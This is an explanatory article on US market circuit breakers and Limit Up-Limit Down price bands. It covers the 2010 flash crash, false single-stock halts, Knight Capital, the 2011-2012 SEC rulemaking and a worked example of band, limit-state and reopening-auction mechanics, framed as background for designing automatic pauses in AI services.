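# Limit Up-Limit Down price bands and the 2012 redesign of US market-wide circuit breakers, with lessons for automatic pauses of AI services

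## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what is a trading halt for?

Limit Up-Limit Down sets a price band for each US stock, the lowest and highest prices at which it may trade, and moves the band through the trading day. If the market in a stock stays stuck at the edge of its band, trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes on every venue in the country. A separate mechanism, the market-wide circuit breaker, stops trading in all US stocks and stock options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, approved the price bands and the present version of the market-wide halt on 31 May 2012. Both were introduced in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about twenty minutes.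 People who design automatic stops for AI services can learn from the years of experience with these mechanisms, provided they know which parts of that record depend on conditions found only in a stock market.

### How US shares trade

A bid is a price at which someone stands ready to buy a share, and an offer is a price at which someone stands ready to sell one. The highest bid and the lowest offer across all exchanges make up the national best bid and offer. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits if no one will trade at that price or better. A market order sets no limit and trades at the best prices available, however bad they are.

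Liquidity is the amount that people will buy or sell close to the current price. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of the two US market regulators wrote within twelve days of the crash, gives an example. One venue has bids for 500 shares at $10.00, 1,500 at $9.99 and 5,000 at $9.97. A seller of 100 shares gets $10.00 a share. A seller of 7,000 uses up all three bids, gets an average of a little under $9.98 a share, and leaves the venue's best bid below $9.97. How far below depends on the other buyers there.

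In 2010 there was sometimes no one bidding near the prevailing price. Exchange rules required market makers, the firms that undertake to quote both a bid and an offer, to keep quoting, but many exchanges did not restrict their prices. A firm that wanted to withdraw could bid one cent, a "stub quote" at which it never expected to trade. Exchanges had once required quotes to be reasonably related to the prevailing market, but dropped that rule, arguing that competition made it unnecessary. Market orders to sell had no minimum price, so they could execute against stub quotes. Many investors also used stop-loss orders, which become market orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale at a low price could trigger the next.

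Trading was also spread across many venues. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1 percent of the volume in its listed stocks in 2005 but 25.1 percent in 2009. The rest went to rival exchanges such as Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and BATS, to about 32 "dark pools" that do not publish their orders, and to more than 200 brokerage firms that matched customers' trades in-house. A 2005 rule links these venues by forbidding each one to trade at a worse price than one that another venue displays and will honour immediately. A data processor, known as the SIP, also combines the quotes and trades from all venues into one public feed.

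No single body runs the whole US stock market. Each exchange writes its own rules, files changes to them with the SEC for approval, and polices its own members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does similar work for brokerage firms. A trading halt that applies everywhere therefore requires the exchanges and FINRA to adopt the same rule.

Index futures trade on separate markets under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The most important on 6 May 2010 was the E-mini, an S&P 500 contract that trades electronically through the Chicago exchange operator CME Group. Each contract represents $50 times the index, or $55,000 of stock when the index is at 1,100. When futures become cheap relative to shares, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads selling pressure from Chicago to New York within moments.

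Exchanges match some orders one by one as they arrive and others in auctions. In an auction, the exchange collects buy and sell orders for a while, then executes them together at the single price that lets the most shares change hands. US stocks open and close each day by auction, and a halted stock restarts with a reopening auction. Auctions suit a market in distress because a buyer who needs thirty seconds to decide can trade on the same terms as one who needs a millisecond.

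### The afternoon of 6 May

Markets were already down that day over the Greek debt crisis. By 2 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost about 1.5 percent. From about 2:32 to 2:51, one trader who was using the E-mini contract to hedge only sold, both as the price fell and as it recovered. That trader accounted for about nine percent of the contract's volume on average. The decline became extremely fast from about 2:40, and the main indices lost more than 5 percent in five minutes.

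At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on CME's system stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the system pauses trading if executing the stop-loss orders waiting below the market in a chain would move the price beyond a set distance, six index points for this contract. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), but the system matched none of them. When matching resumed, the price rose.

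Share indices reached their lows between 2:45 and 2:47. The Dow fell to 9,872.57, about 9.2 percent below the previous close, and by 2:50 it had recovered to 10,232. It ended the day down 3.2 percent.

About 86 percent of US-listed securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 percent did, and some briefly lost nearly all their value. More than 7,400 trades took place at five cents a share or less, which suggests that they had run into stub quotes. A smaller number of securities rose to more than 25 percent above the previous day's close. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the country, traded at $39.37 at 2:47:15, 36 percent below its price seven minutes earlier. According to CME Group, the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent a share at 2:47:54. By then the futures had been trading again for more than two minutes, and rising. The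 five-second pause in futures trading may have helped the broad market, but it did not help these stocks in time.

It is hard to tell how much the pause helped the broad market. The price fell, the pause came, and the price recovered, but buyers might have returned at 2:45:33 anyway, with the index so far below its level minutes before. There is a reason to think the pause helped, because a chain of stop-loss orders can run faster than anyone can send a new bid, and five seconds is a long time for trading firms whose programs react in thousandths of a second. The same safeguard had been triggered several times in the autumn of 2008, so CME had not improvised it.

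CME Group blames part of the damage in individual stocks on poor coordination among the stock exchanges. On the NYSE, a large enough price move triggered a "liquidity replenishment point", which switched the stock from automatic to manual trading. Roughly 1,000 securities hit one between 2:30 and 3:00. Other venues did not have to wait, so orders went to them instead, where there may have been fewer buyers. CME has an interest in this account, since suspicion had fallen first on its futures. The CFTC and SEC staffs did not settle the question, but their data limit how much the NYSE's slowdown can explain. Nearly 83 percent of the securities with the most extreme trades did not trade on the NYSE at all, so the slowdown cannot have affected them directly. Most of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and themselves trade like a share. Their main exchange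 was NYSE Arca, and Nasdaq had stopped sending orders there at 2:37 because it judged Arca's responses too slow. But no brokerage firm is known to have done the same before the market hit bottom, so Nasdaq's decision is a doubtful cause too.

The same staffs found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism. In their final findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September 2010, they concluded that a large automated sell order can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. They also warned that high trading volume does not guarantee enough buyers. Some 19.4 billion shares traded on 6 May, about 2.2 times the daily average of late 2009, yet for several minutes hundreds of securities had hardly any buyers.

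Afterwards, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities because they judged the prices too far from the 2:40 p.m. level. They chose the cut-off, 60 percent, only after the event.

The market-wide halts in force since 1988 did not fire, because even the lowest threshold required a fall of 10 percent in the Dow.

### The case for deciding in advance

Those halts were a response to an earlier and much larger crash on 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) to find out why. Its report, published that January, is usually called the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. Much of the selling came from "portfolio insurers", institutions that followed a formula for selling more as prices fell. On 19 October three of them sold just under $2 billion of shares, and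 three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Each strategy assumed that it could always find buyers, but there were too few when so many institutions sold at once. Over the four trading days to 19 October, the market lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of publicly held shares changed owners.

The Brady Report's central argument is that markets stop in a crisis whether or not anyone has planned for it. In October 1987 the NYSE's electronic order system clogged, phone lines jammed, some market makers failed to respond, and exchanges suspended individual stocks, options and futures as each saw fit. The report called these "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" and considered it far better to design halts beforehand and coordinate them. A decade later, the *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers*, written by staff of the US financial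 regulators, likewise described the purpose of the 1988 rules as replacing improvised, destabilising halts with orderly ones.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought a planned halt would also have benefits of its own. It gives firms time to settle up and check that everyone they trade with is still solvent. It lets an exchange publish the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which may bring in investors who think the price has fallen too far. Because traders know the rule in advance, it also discourages strategies that count on selling huge amounts in a short time, even before any halt happens. An emergency stop that officials invent on the day cannot have this effect, because traders could not have planned for it.

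These benefits need very different lengths of time. Nobody can check a counterparty's solvency in five seconds, and solvency was not the problem on 6 May 2010, so the E-mini pause could help only by letting new bids arrive. A market-wide halt of many minutes can in principle provide both benefits, but it does much more harm to everyone it shuts out.

The drawback of a halt is that people who need to trade cannot. A fund may have to raise cash for customers who are withdrawing, an investor may have to sell to meet a lender's demand for more collateral, and a bank may want to hedge a new risk. A halt leaves each of them with an unwanted position and no current price to value it by. The Task Force conceded this but answered that a violent market keeps people from trading anyway. That answer is persuasive for a day like 19 October 1987, when the systems were failing, but weaker for a halt that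 comes early in an orderly fall, when a seller could still have found a buyer. Gould (1988) made that objection in testimony, arguing that prices have to be free to adjust and that narrow limits that frequently shut the market would do more harm than the volatility they were meant to reduce.

The other condition was coordination, because a partial stop in one market can make things worse in another. In October 1987, the NYSE's order system became useless for trading shares against futures, so the futures market lost the buyers who normally made that trade. Futures fell to a discount, which put more pressure on shares. The NYSE's slowdown in 2010 raised the same worry about venues that traded the same stock.

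### Blocking a price, pausing a stock, halting the market

"Trading halt" covers several tools that differ widely in how much they disrupt trading. The mildest blocks a trade at a bad price and leaves everything else running. On 6 May CME's system rejected any E-mini order more than 12 points, about 1 percent, from the last trade. BATS and Nasdaq cancelled any part of a market order that would have executed more than about 5 percent from the best quote. This kind of block catches typing errors and one-cent sales. It does little against a slide, because the permitted range moves down with each new trade and a price can fall a long way in small steps without reaching the limit. It can also block trades at a fair price, if bad news has made a share worth 20 percent less and the rule does not yet allow anyone to sell it that low.

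Pausing one stock goes further, because nobody can trade it at any price while orders build up for an auction that sets a new price. The harm falls mostly on the stock's holders, including funds, and on traders who use it as a hedge. If one venue keeps trading, orders go there, which weakens the pause.

Of these tools, only a market-wide halt gives the whole financial system time to collect payments and assess the situation. It also prevents all investors from selling, including those whose shares were trading normally. On 6 May, it would have stopped trading in the great majority of stocks, which had fallen roughly in line with the index, to deal with the minority in which the market had broken down.

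The E-mini had both a block on bad prices and a pause that afternoon, and nearly all trading in the contract ran through a single system that could enforce them. For stocks, some exchanges had price checks and another had a slowdown, but each applied only on its own exchange. There was also a market-wide halt, but the crash was too small to trigger it. Nothing could stop trading in just one stock everywhere at once, and within weeks the exchanges proposed a pilot rule to do that.

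## Why were halts on single stocks replaced by price bands?

The exchanges and FINRA filed a pilot rule for single-stock circuit breakers on 18 and 19 May 2010, less than two weeks after the flash crash, and the SEC approved it on 10 June. If a stock's price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, the exchange that listed it had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The listing exchange announced the pause over the public data feed, and all other exchanges and brokerage firms had to stop trading the stock too. The listing exchange could delay reopening if buy and sell orders were badly out of balance, but the other exchanges could resume without it ten minutes after the pause began.

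The rule applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., because the exchanges did not want it to interfere with the market's open and close. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses* (2010) includes an objection from the bank Credit Suisse, which calculated that S&P 500 stocks trade about 6 percent of their daily volume in the first 15 minutes and 18 percent in the last 25. The rule was therefore off for nearly a quarter of trading in these stocks, at the times of day when prices swing most.

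The first stage covered only S&P 500 stocks. Accenture, which had traded at one cent on 6 May, was not in that index and was not covered until the second stage in September 2010. That stage added the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and a list of heavily traded exchange-traded funds, along with smaller funds that tracked similar assets. The third stage added nearly all remaining stocks from 8 August 2011. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Expanding the Pilot Rule* (2011), the trigger for these stocks was 30 percent, or 50 percent for those under $1, because thinly traded and cheap stocks make large moves more often.

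People who wrote to the SEC in June 2010 had already suggested better designs. Some wanted the trigger to depend on quotes instead of trades, some wanted price limits like those in futures markets, and some wanted the rule to cover the whole day. The asset manager BlackRock calculated that a 10 percent trigger would have paused only 58 of the S&P 500 stocks on 6 May, compared with 309 for a 5 percent trigger. The SEC still approved the rule as a useful first step and left other changes for later. The price bands eventually included all three suggestions.

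### Halts caused by a single bad trade

The single-stock circuit breaker could act only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price, so it could not prevent that trade. It also could not distinguish a typing error from a crash.

The first single-stock pause came on 16 June 2010, in shares of the Washington Post Company. Three trades on NYSE Arca took the price from about $450 to $919, and the exchange cancelled all three. "It was simply an error," an NYSE spokesman said in the Daily Herald's *NYSE halts trading of Wash Post shares*. The stock ended the day up 37 cents. On 29 June, one trade at $3.31 triggered a pause in Citigroup, which had been trading at around $3.80, as Fortune (2010) reported. On 6 July, trading in the oil company Anadarko paused after 200 shares sold for $100,000 each.

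In an odder case, Cisco's stock was paused on 29 July, when it traded as high as $26 after closing at $23.39 the day before. Officials first took the $26 trade for a mistake but then let it stand. Fortune (2010) remarked that it was therefore unclear what the pause had accomplished.

Trading in the steelmaker Nucor paused on 14 September 2010 after 100 shares traded at a penny each on the CBOE Stock Exchange. The exchange told Barr (2010), in *Nucor's single stock flash crash (updated)*, that it had received a large order, filled what it could, and sent the rest to other exchanges. Some of that came back unfilled and used up every remaining bid on the CBOE Stock Exchange, down to one cent. Nucor reopened five minutes later at between $39 and $40, the range in which it traded for most of the day.

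These false triggers did limited harm. Each stopped a sound stock for five minutes, and the stock came back near its old price. Fortune thought the breakers were worthwhile, partly because they made exchange officials pay attention. But the trading firm Themis Trading, in *200 shares of APC at $100,000/shr triggers circuit breaker*, pointed out that anyone able to report a trade could now stop a stock, by accident or on purpose. It proposed requiring a minimum number of trades and a check against the national best bid and offer before a halt. Another trading firm, Molinete, worried that one bad trade could stop a large index fund that many dealers use to hedge, leading those dealers to withdraw from other markets.

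Molinete also estimated that mistaken trades would have set off the rule at least 238 times in the previous 18 months, or about three times a week. The real rate was lower, with seven pauses in six stocks in about ten weeks to 25 August, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Expanding the Pilot Rule* (2010). The period Molinete studied began in early 2009, when markets were in much worse shape, which may explain some of the difference.

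In that order the SEC agreed that false triggers were a problem and reported a partial remedy. The listing exchanges could already disregard a mistaken trade, and they were about to automate this by screening out trades outside the national best bid and offer. False triggers continued, including Nucor's four days after the order. According to Fortune (2012), Apple shares opened at about $600 on 23 March 2012, traded at $542.80 on a BATS exchange, stopped trading for five minutes, and resumed at $597.58.

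Trades could also go through after a pause was triggered but before every venue had stopped (Federal Register, 2010), so the exchanges had to write rules for cancelling them. These rules set fixed percentages, whereas the exchanges had chosen the cut-off for 6 May after the event.

### Knight Capital and the uncovered hours

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a firm that executed orders for large brokers, flooded the market with trades from the opening bell. Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges, which activated a defective old function that could not detect when an order was complete. The SEC found that in the first 45 minutes the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers.

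The pilot's circuit breaker did not apply until 9:45, so it could not pause any stock for the first 15 of those minutes. It is hard to tell how much difference that made. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, but a move that large could have happened inside or outside the covered hours. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said that the breakers had halted individual stocks that morning and that the measures adopted after the flash crash had helped limit the damage.

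Longer hours for the circuit breaker would probably have restrained some of the early price swings. They would not have stopped Knight's program, because the circuit breaker paused individual stocks and the fault was at a firm. While one stock was paused, Knight could keep sending orders in the others, and it could keep losing money in any stock that moved by less than the trigger. Its trading losses came to $461.1 million. Only a control on Knight's own orders could have stopped them at the source, and SEC rules already required firms with direct market access to have such controls.

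### The proposal of April 2011

By then the SEC had already approved a replacement. On 5 April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA filed the Limit Up-Limit Down Plan (LULD Plan), and the SEC (2011) announced that it would replace the circuit breaker with price bands tied to recent prices. The bands were 5 percent above and below the reference price for Tier 1, the large and heavily traded securities, and 10 percent for Tier 2, the rest, with exceptions for low-priced stocks. If the best offer fell to the lower band, or the best bid rose to the upper one, the stock would enter a 15-second limit state. Trading would pause for five minutes only if orders at the band were still waiting after 15 seconds.

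Price bands would have prevented every false trigger described above. With Citigroup at $3.80, the lower band would have been about $3.61, so the exchanges would have refused the trade at $3.31, with no need to cancel it afterwards or halt the stock.

When the SEC (2011) published the proposal, it asked for comments on nearly every detail, including what level of volatility counts as excessive. It received eighteen letters. Ten writers broadly supported the Plan but wanted changes, and a few opposed it. The SEC postponed its decision three times. Its final order, *Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis, the National Market System Plan* (2012), published in the Federal Register, describes the dispute.

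Several writers found the reference price too complicated. It was the average price of trades over the past five minutes, but it changed only when that average had moved by at least 1 percent, and each new value had to last at least 30 seconds. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, suggested recalculating it every 30 seconds and giving larger trades more weight, so that nobody could shift the average by splitting an order into many small ones. The trading firm GETCO preferred to fix the reference at the previous day's close, as futures markets do. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, suggested the day's opening price.

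The exchanges kept their version. They argued that a moving reference suited a band as narrow as 5 percent, that the 1 percent rule would keep down the number of messages, and that a simple average would limit the effect of any one mistaken trade. The first point seems right. With a fixed reference and a 5 percent band, a stock whose value fell 8 percent on bad news could not trade at its new value without a further step, such as a pause and a reset. The case for a simple average is less clear, because it protects against one huge bad trade but is more vulnerable than a size-weighted average to a flurry of tiny ones.

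A harder problem was that a stock could get stuck. Suppose the lower band is $95, the best bid is $94.90 and the best offer is $95.40. Nobody may sell at $94.90, because that is outside the band, and no buyer wants to pay $95.40. But the offer has not reached $95, so no limit state or pause begins. The Plan calls this a straddle state, and Molinete warned that it could last indefinitely. Deutsche Bank and the Managed Funds Association wanted a limit state to begin as soon as either the best bid or the best offer moved outside the band.

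In November 2011 the exchanges replied that sellers would generally lower their offers to the band, which would start the limit state, or that the reference price would fall, lowering the band until the bid was back inside it. Neither was certain. The reference price falls only if recent trades are at lower prices than the older ones dropping out of its five-minute average, and a stuck stock may have few recent trades. In May 2012 the exchanges partly conceded. They allowed the exchange that lists a stock to declare a pause manually if the stock was in a straddle state and its trading was far enough from its normal pattern. This avoids pausing thinly traded stocks that normally have a wide gap between bid and offer, but it also brings human judgement back into an automatic system. The SEC thought the change would "at least partially" meet the concern.

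CME Group opposed the Plan for a different reason, warning that in a market-wide crisis it would end up "undermining rather than promoting liquidity". Dealers in index futures and index funds protect themselves by trading the shares in the index. If many large stocks paused at once, the dealers could not do that, and the published index would be partly out of date, so they might withdraw just when others needed to trade with them. CME had also argued in 2010 that pauses in large stocks could distort the index used to trigger market-wide halts. It preferred market-wide halts combined with automatic checks on orders and brief pauses like its own five-second one.

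The SEC had partly accepted this reasoning in 2010, when it decided that index funds should pause like the stocks they hold. It acknowledged that the same argument applied to futures, but noted that futures markets had their own safeguards. In 2011 the exchanges answered CME mainly by saying that investors should not have to wait for the stock, options and futures markets to agree on a common system. The SEC called the objection serious, but replied that individual stocks needed protection and that it was approving tighter market-wide halts on the same day. A lower threshold makes a market-wide halt more likely in a broad crash, but it does not fix an index calculated from stale prices. CME's objection was unresolved when the Plan took effect, and it could be tested only on a day with many simultaneous pauses.

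Commenters disagreed about how long the limit state should last. The fund manager Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, wanted 30 seconds so that investors had time to react and fewer stocks paused. Three others wanted five seconds, which they thought was plenty for modern trading systems. The exchanges kept it at 15 seconds and promised to review the length.

Six commenters objected to bands in the last minutes of the day, when many traders have to complete their positions. Knight Capital, whose trading program failed at the opening bell a year later, also wanted no bands in the first five minutes, arguing that price information is critical then. In the final design, the exchanges kept the bands on all day but doubled their width near the open and the close.

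Besides the manual pause, the main concessions were a 20 percent band for stocks priced between $0.75 and $3, exemptions for some trades that do not reflect the current price, and an advisory committee of brokers and investors.

### A one-year pilot that lasted six

The SEC approved the Plan on 31 May 2012. It thought the best bid and offer would be steadier signals than a single trade, and that the 15-second wait would let brief gaps in trading close without a pause, so the bands could be narrower than the old 10 percent trigger. If the price had to move further, trading could pause and reopen at any price.

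The SEC also had simulations. NYSE staff replayed 6 May with price bands and found that Accenture's worst five-minute fall would have been 6.43 percent instead of 99.98 percent. SEC staff estimated that trading would have paused in only one large index stock in three months. These results support the design, but the NYSE simulation left out limit states and pauses, and replaying old data cannot show how traders would behave once they knew the rule.

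For that reason the SEC approved the Plan for only one year. It said many of the objections were hard to judge without practical experience, and for the time being it deferred to the exchanges, which run the markets every day. The first phase would cover only Tier 1 stocks and leave out the first 15 minutes and last half hour of trading, much like the old pilot. Six months later the bands would extend to all stocks and the whole day. Deutsche Bank asked the exchanges to study the first phase before starting the second, and a New York traders' association wanted the SEC to approve the second phase separately. The Plan required neither.

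The exchanges planned to introduce the bands on 4 February 2013 but started in April. The SEC did not make the Plan permanent until April 2019. The earlier pilot of single-stock halts also outlasted its original term. It was due to end in December 2010, but the exchanges repeatedly extended it until the bands replaced it. An expiry date forces regulators to review a rule, but they can hardly let it lapse once exchanges and brokers have built systems around it and investors rely on it.

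The exchanges agreed to give the SEC a record of every limit state and pause, and to assess whether the bands were the right width and the 15-second wait the right length. This information was enough to show how often the mechanism was triggered and which stocks had bands that were too tight. It was much weaker evidence on whether the bands made the market calmer, because every Tier 1 stock got them at about the same time, which left no comparable group without them.

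## How do the price bands work, step by step?

The price bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. New York time, and each stock goes through the same steps all day. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) includes the current text of the Plan.

### The reference price

The five-minute average used to set the reference price includes only trades that can update the published last sale price. If the stock has not traded for five minutes, the old reference price still applies.

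The data processor recalculates the average continuously, but the 1 percent and 30-second rules keep it from adopting every new value.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $50.00 at 10:00 a.m. Its band extends 5 percent either side, from $47.50 to $52.50. By 10:02, selling has lowered the average to $49.60. That is only 0.8 percent below the reference price, so the band does not move. A burst of sales at lower prices brings the average to $49.40 at 10:03, 1.2 percent below the reference price. The old reference price has been in force for more than 30 seconds, so $49.40 replaces it, and the band now runs from $46.93 to $51.87.

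The 1 percent step makes the band lopsided between updates. At 10:02, with the average at $49.60, the lower band was 4.2 percent below the average and the upper band was 5.8 percent above it. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for brokers and banks, pointed out in 2011 that a nominal 5 percent limit could be closer to 4 percent in practice.

The first reference price of the day is the price of the listing exchange's opening auction, since there are no earlier trades to average. For the next five minutes, the average covers only trades since the opening. If the exchange opens with quotes but no trade, the reference price is the previous day's official closing price, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, through which the exchanges and FINRA run the Plan. If the exchange has not opened the stock by 9:35,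 the processor averages any trades on other venues. A stock that opens late therefore appears to have no band for its first five minutes. SIFMA asked about this gap before the Plan began.

### Tiers and percentages

The band comes from one formula:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The processor rounds the price bands to the nearest cent. The percentage used to set the bands depends on the stock's tier, its previous closing price, and the time of day.

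| Previous day's closing price | Tier 1, until 3:35 p.m. | Tier 2, until 3:35 p.m. | Tier 1, last 25 minutes | Tier 2, last 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | Double | Double |

Tier 1 is the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, plus exchange-traded funds and similar products that trade more than $2 million a day on average. The exchanges update the list of funds every January and July. Tier 2 is everything else the Plan covers. The Plan excludes rights and warrants, which let their holders buy shares at a set price.

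Low-priced stocks get wider bands because a move of a cent or two is a large percentage of their price. The SEC staff's simulation also pointed to wider limits for them. For stocks under 75 cents, the limit is 15 cents at prices down to 20 cents and 75 percent below that. The limit doesn't jump at 75 cents, because 20 percent of 75 cents is 15 cents, but it does at $3.00. A Tier 1 stock that closed at $3.01 may move about 15 cents from its reference price the next day, while one that closed at $3.00 may move 60 cents.

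The percentage stays the same all day, even if the price crosses one of these lines. A Tier 2 stock that closed at $3.20 and falls to $2.50 keeps its 10 percent band until the next morning, when it gets the 20 percent band.

Leveraged funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily move of an index. They are all in Tier 2, and the Plan multiplies their percentage band by the same factor. A fund that aims for three times the index's move has a 30 percent band, because an ordinary 4 percent drop in the index should take the fund down 12 percent.

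Jarkowski (2023), writing for the exchanges in *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, says the tiers are meant to match each band to how much a security's price normally moves. The match is poor for funds. The $2 million cut-off came from the old single-stock circuit breaker, which the exchanges had written too quickly after the flash crash to study the cut-off. When they did study it, they found that unleveraged Tier 2 funds had slightly steadier quotes in 2021 than the ordinary company stocks in Tier 1, whose bands are half as wide. The exchanges proposed moving nearly all funds into Tier 1, but the 2026 text of the plan still has the $2 million cut-off.

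In the last 25 minutes, the percentages double for all Tier 1 securities and for Tier 2 securities at $3.00 or less. Tier 2 stocks above $3.00 stay at 10 percent, so the two tiers then have the same bands. With a reference price of $49.40, the example stock's band would run from $44.46 to $54.34. The Plan the SEC approved in 2012 also doubled the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day, but the current text does not.

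### Who calculates, who publishes and who refuses

Two data processors, the Securities Industry Automation Corporation and one run by Nasdaq, calculate the bands. Each handles the stocks whose quotes and trades it already combines. They publish the bands over the same public feed. In 2011, the exchanges promised that the processors would repeat the current bands every 15 seconds. The processors cannot block a trade themselves.

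That duty applies to every trading centre, including exchanges, dark pools and brokerage firms that match customers' orders in-house. Each must maintain written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent trades outside the band. A trade outside the band is therefore not always a violation, since a firm with sound procedures can still have a fault. Each exchange, and FINRA, must enforce the requirement on its own members.

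Venues also may not display an offer to sell below the lower band or a bid to buy above the upper band. They may display a bid below the lower band or an offer above the upper band, but the processor marks these quotes as non-executable. For example, if the lower band is $46.93, a buyer may bid $46.50 and wait for the price to fall, and the mark shows sellers that they cannot trade at that price yet. An offer at $46.50 may not be displayed because it would attract buyers to a trade that no venue may carry out.

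The Managed Funds Association wanted the venues to display all quotes and mark the ones outside the band. It argued that a broker should be able to post a customer's order at the customer's own price, where an exchange might otherwise move it to the edge of the band. The exchanges replied that so many unusable quotes would confuse investors. But when those quotes are hidden during a fall, the public can see that sellers have gathered at the lower band but not how much lower they would sell.

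The listing exchange's opening, reopening and closing auctions are exempt from the price bands. So are certain trades whose prices do not reflect the current market, such as some sales at an average price. These trades do not normally update the last sale price, so they do not distort the reference price.

Several commenters in 2011 doubted that the processors could do the job. Until then, the processors had mainly passed on other people's data, and now every venue would depend on numbers they produced. SIFMA wanted them to be able to detect bad or delayed data and stop publishing bands. Themis Trading asked whether firms with computers next to an exchange's could work out the next band before the public feed carried it, and trade on that. The exchanges said the processors were well suited to the task and promised to monitor them. That did not answer Themis Trading's question, which applies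 to any formula that uses public trades, though the 1 percent step and the 30-second minimum limit how often a firm could gain this advantage.

If a reference price exists but the processor has not yet published a band, a venue may calculate the band itself and use it until the official one arrives.

### The limit state

At 10:03:20, twenty seconds after the lower band moved to $46.93, a large seller fills all the bids above that price. The seller would accept $46.50, but no venue may display an offer that low. Depending on the venue and the customer's instructions, the order may be rejected or moved up to $46.93. Here it moves up, so the national best offer now equals the lower band.

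That starts the 15-second limit state. The processor marks the quote at the band as a limit state quotation and stops updating the reference price and the band.

Trading can continue during the limit state. Anyone willing to pay $46.93 can buy at once, and trades can also take place at any higher price inside the band, but nobody can sell for less than $46.93. The exchanges chose 15 seconds as long enough to attract more buyers without a pause, but short enough not to leave traders uncertain for long.

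The limit state ends without a pause only if traders execute or cancel every order at the band within the 15 seconds. If sellers are offering 8,000 shares at $46.93 and a buyer takes 5,000, the clock keeps running. If another buyer takes the remaining 3,000 at 10:03:28 and no one else offers at that price, the limit state ends. The processor immediately calculates a new average, which includes the trades made during the limit state. If the average is $48.80, the new band runs from $46.36 to $51.24. The stock can now fall another 57 cents, and if sellers lower the offer to $46.36, a new 15-second limit state begins. A price can therefore fall in steps without causing a pause. In 2025, only about one in nine limit states ended in a pause.

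The Managed Funds Association called the exit rule arbitrary and open to manipulation, since one order arriving at the band in the last second could trigger a pause. SIFMA suggested that a stock should leave the limit state only when someone had entered a new bid and a new offer that could both execute. The exchanges asked who would have to enter them. The worry about manipulation is reasonable, but a manipulator who forces a pause this way takes a risk, because they have to offer real shares at the band price and anyone who thinks that price is too low can buy them.

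Another commenter, an investment professional in Chicago, objected that trades during a limit state "do not represent the true equilibrium of supply and demand". That is correct, because sellers at $46.93 may be willing to go lower. But the objection applies to any limit on prices, and the 15-second limit keeps the artificial price from lasting long.

The Plan does not cover stock options, but traders who sell options usually protect themselves by trading the stock. The New York traders' association warned that a limit state would make this harder and lead option dealers to quote worse prices. It also expected the options exchanges to respond differently from one another. Some might reject every market order for options on the affected stock, while others might reject only orders on the side of the market that had caused the limit state.

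### The pause and the reopening auction

If shares are still on offer for $46.93 at 10:03:35, the listing exchange must declare a trading pause. It notifies the data processor, which announces the pause to the public. During the pause, traders may still enter orders, and venues may display bids and offers.

Five minutes later, at 10:08:35, the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction. The auction price may be outside the old band, but it must fall within separate limits called collars. According to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*, the collars start from the band that caused the pause, here $46.93. The lower collar is 5 percent below that, at $44.58. The upper collar is the old upper band, $51.87, which leaves plenty of room for the price to bounce back.

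Suppose the most shares would trade at $45.20. That price is within the collars, so the auction executes, trading resumes on all venues, and $45.20 becomes the new reference price. The band is now $42.94 to $47.46, and the steps above begin again.

If the right price is $43.00, the auction cannot take place yet, so the exchange extends the pause by five minutes to give more buyers time to arrive. According to the SEC, an exchange extends the pause if the auction price would fall outside the collars or if there are too many market orders on one side to execute them all. Each extension widens the collar by another 5 percent of the starting price, but only in the direction the stock was already moving. In the example, the first extension moves the lower collar to about $42.24, which allows an auction at $43.00. The exchange can end an extension early once the conditions for reopening are met.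 The processors publish the collars and the number of extensions, in a format that NYSE set out for testing, so traders can see how far the price may move.

The pause has no fixed maximum length, and only the listing exchange can end it. The original Plan let other venues resume trading after ten minutes, but the SEC approved a change to this rule in January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017). The LULD Plan's website still describes the older rule. The change keeps venues from resuming trading at scattered prices while the main auction still lacks enough buyers, but it also makes everyone depend on one exchange to end the pause.

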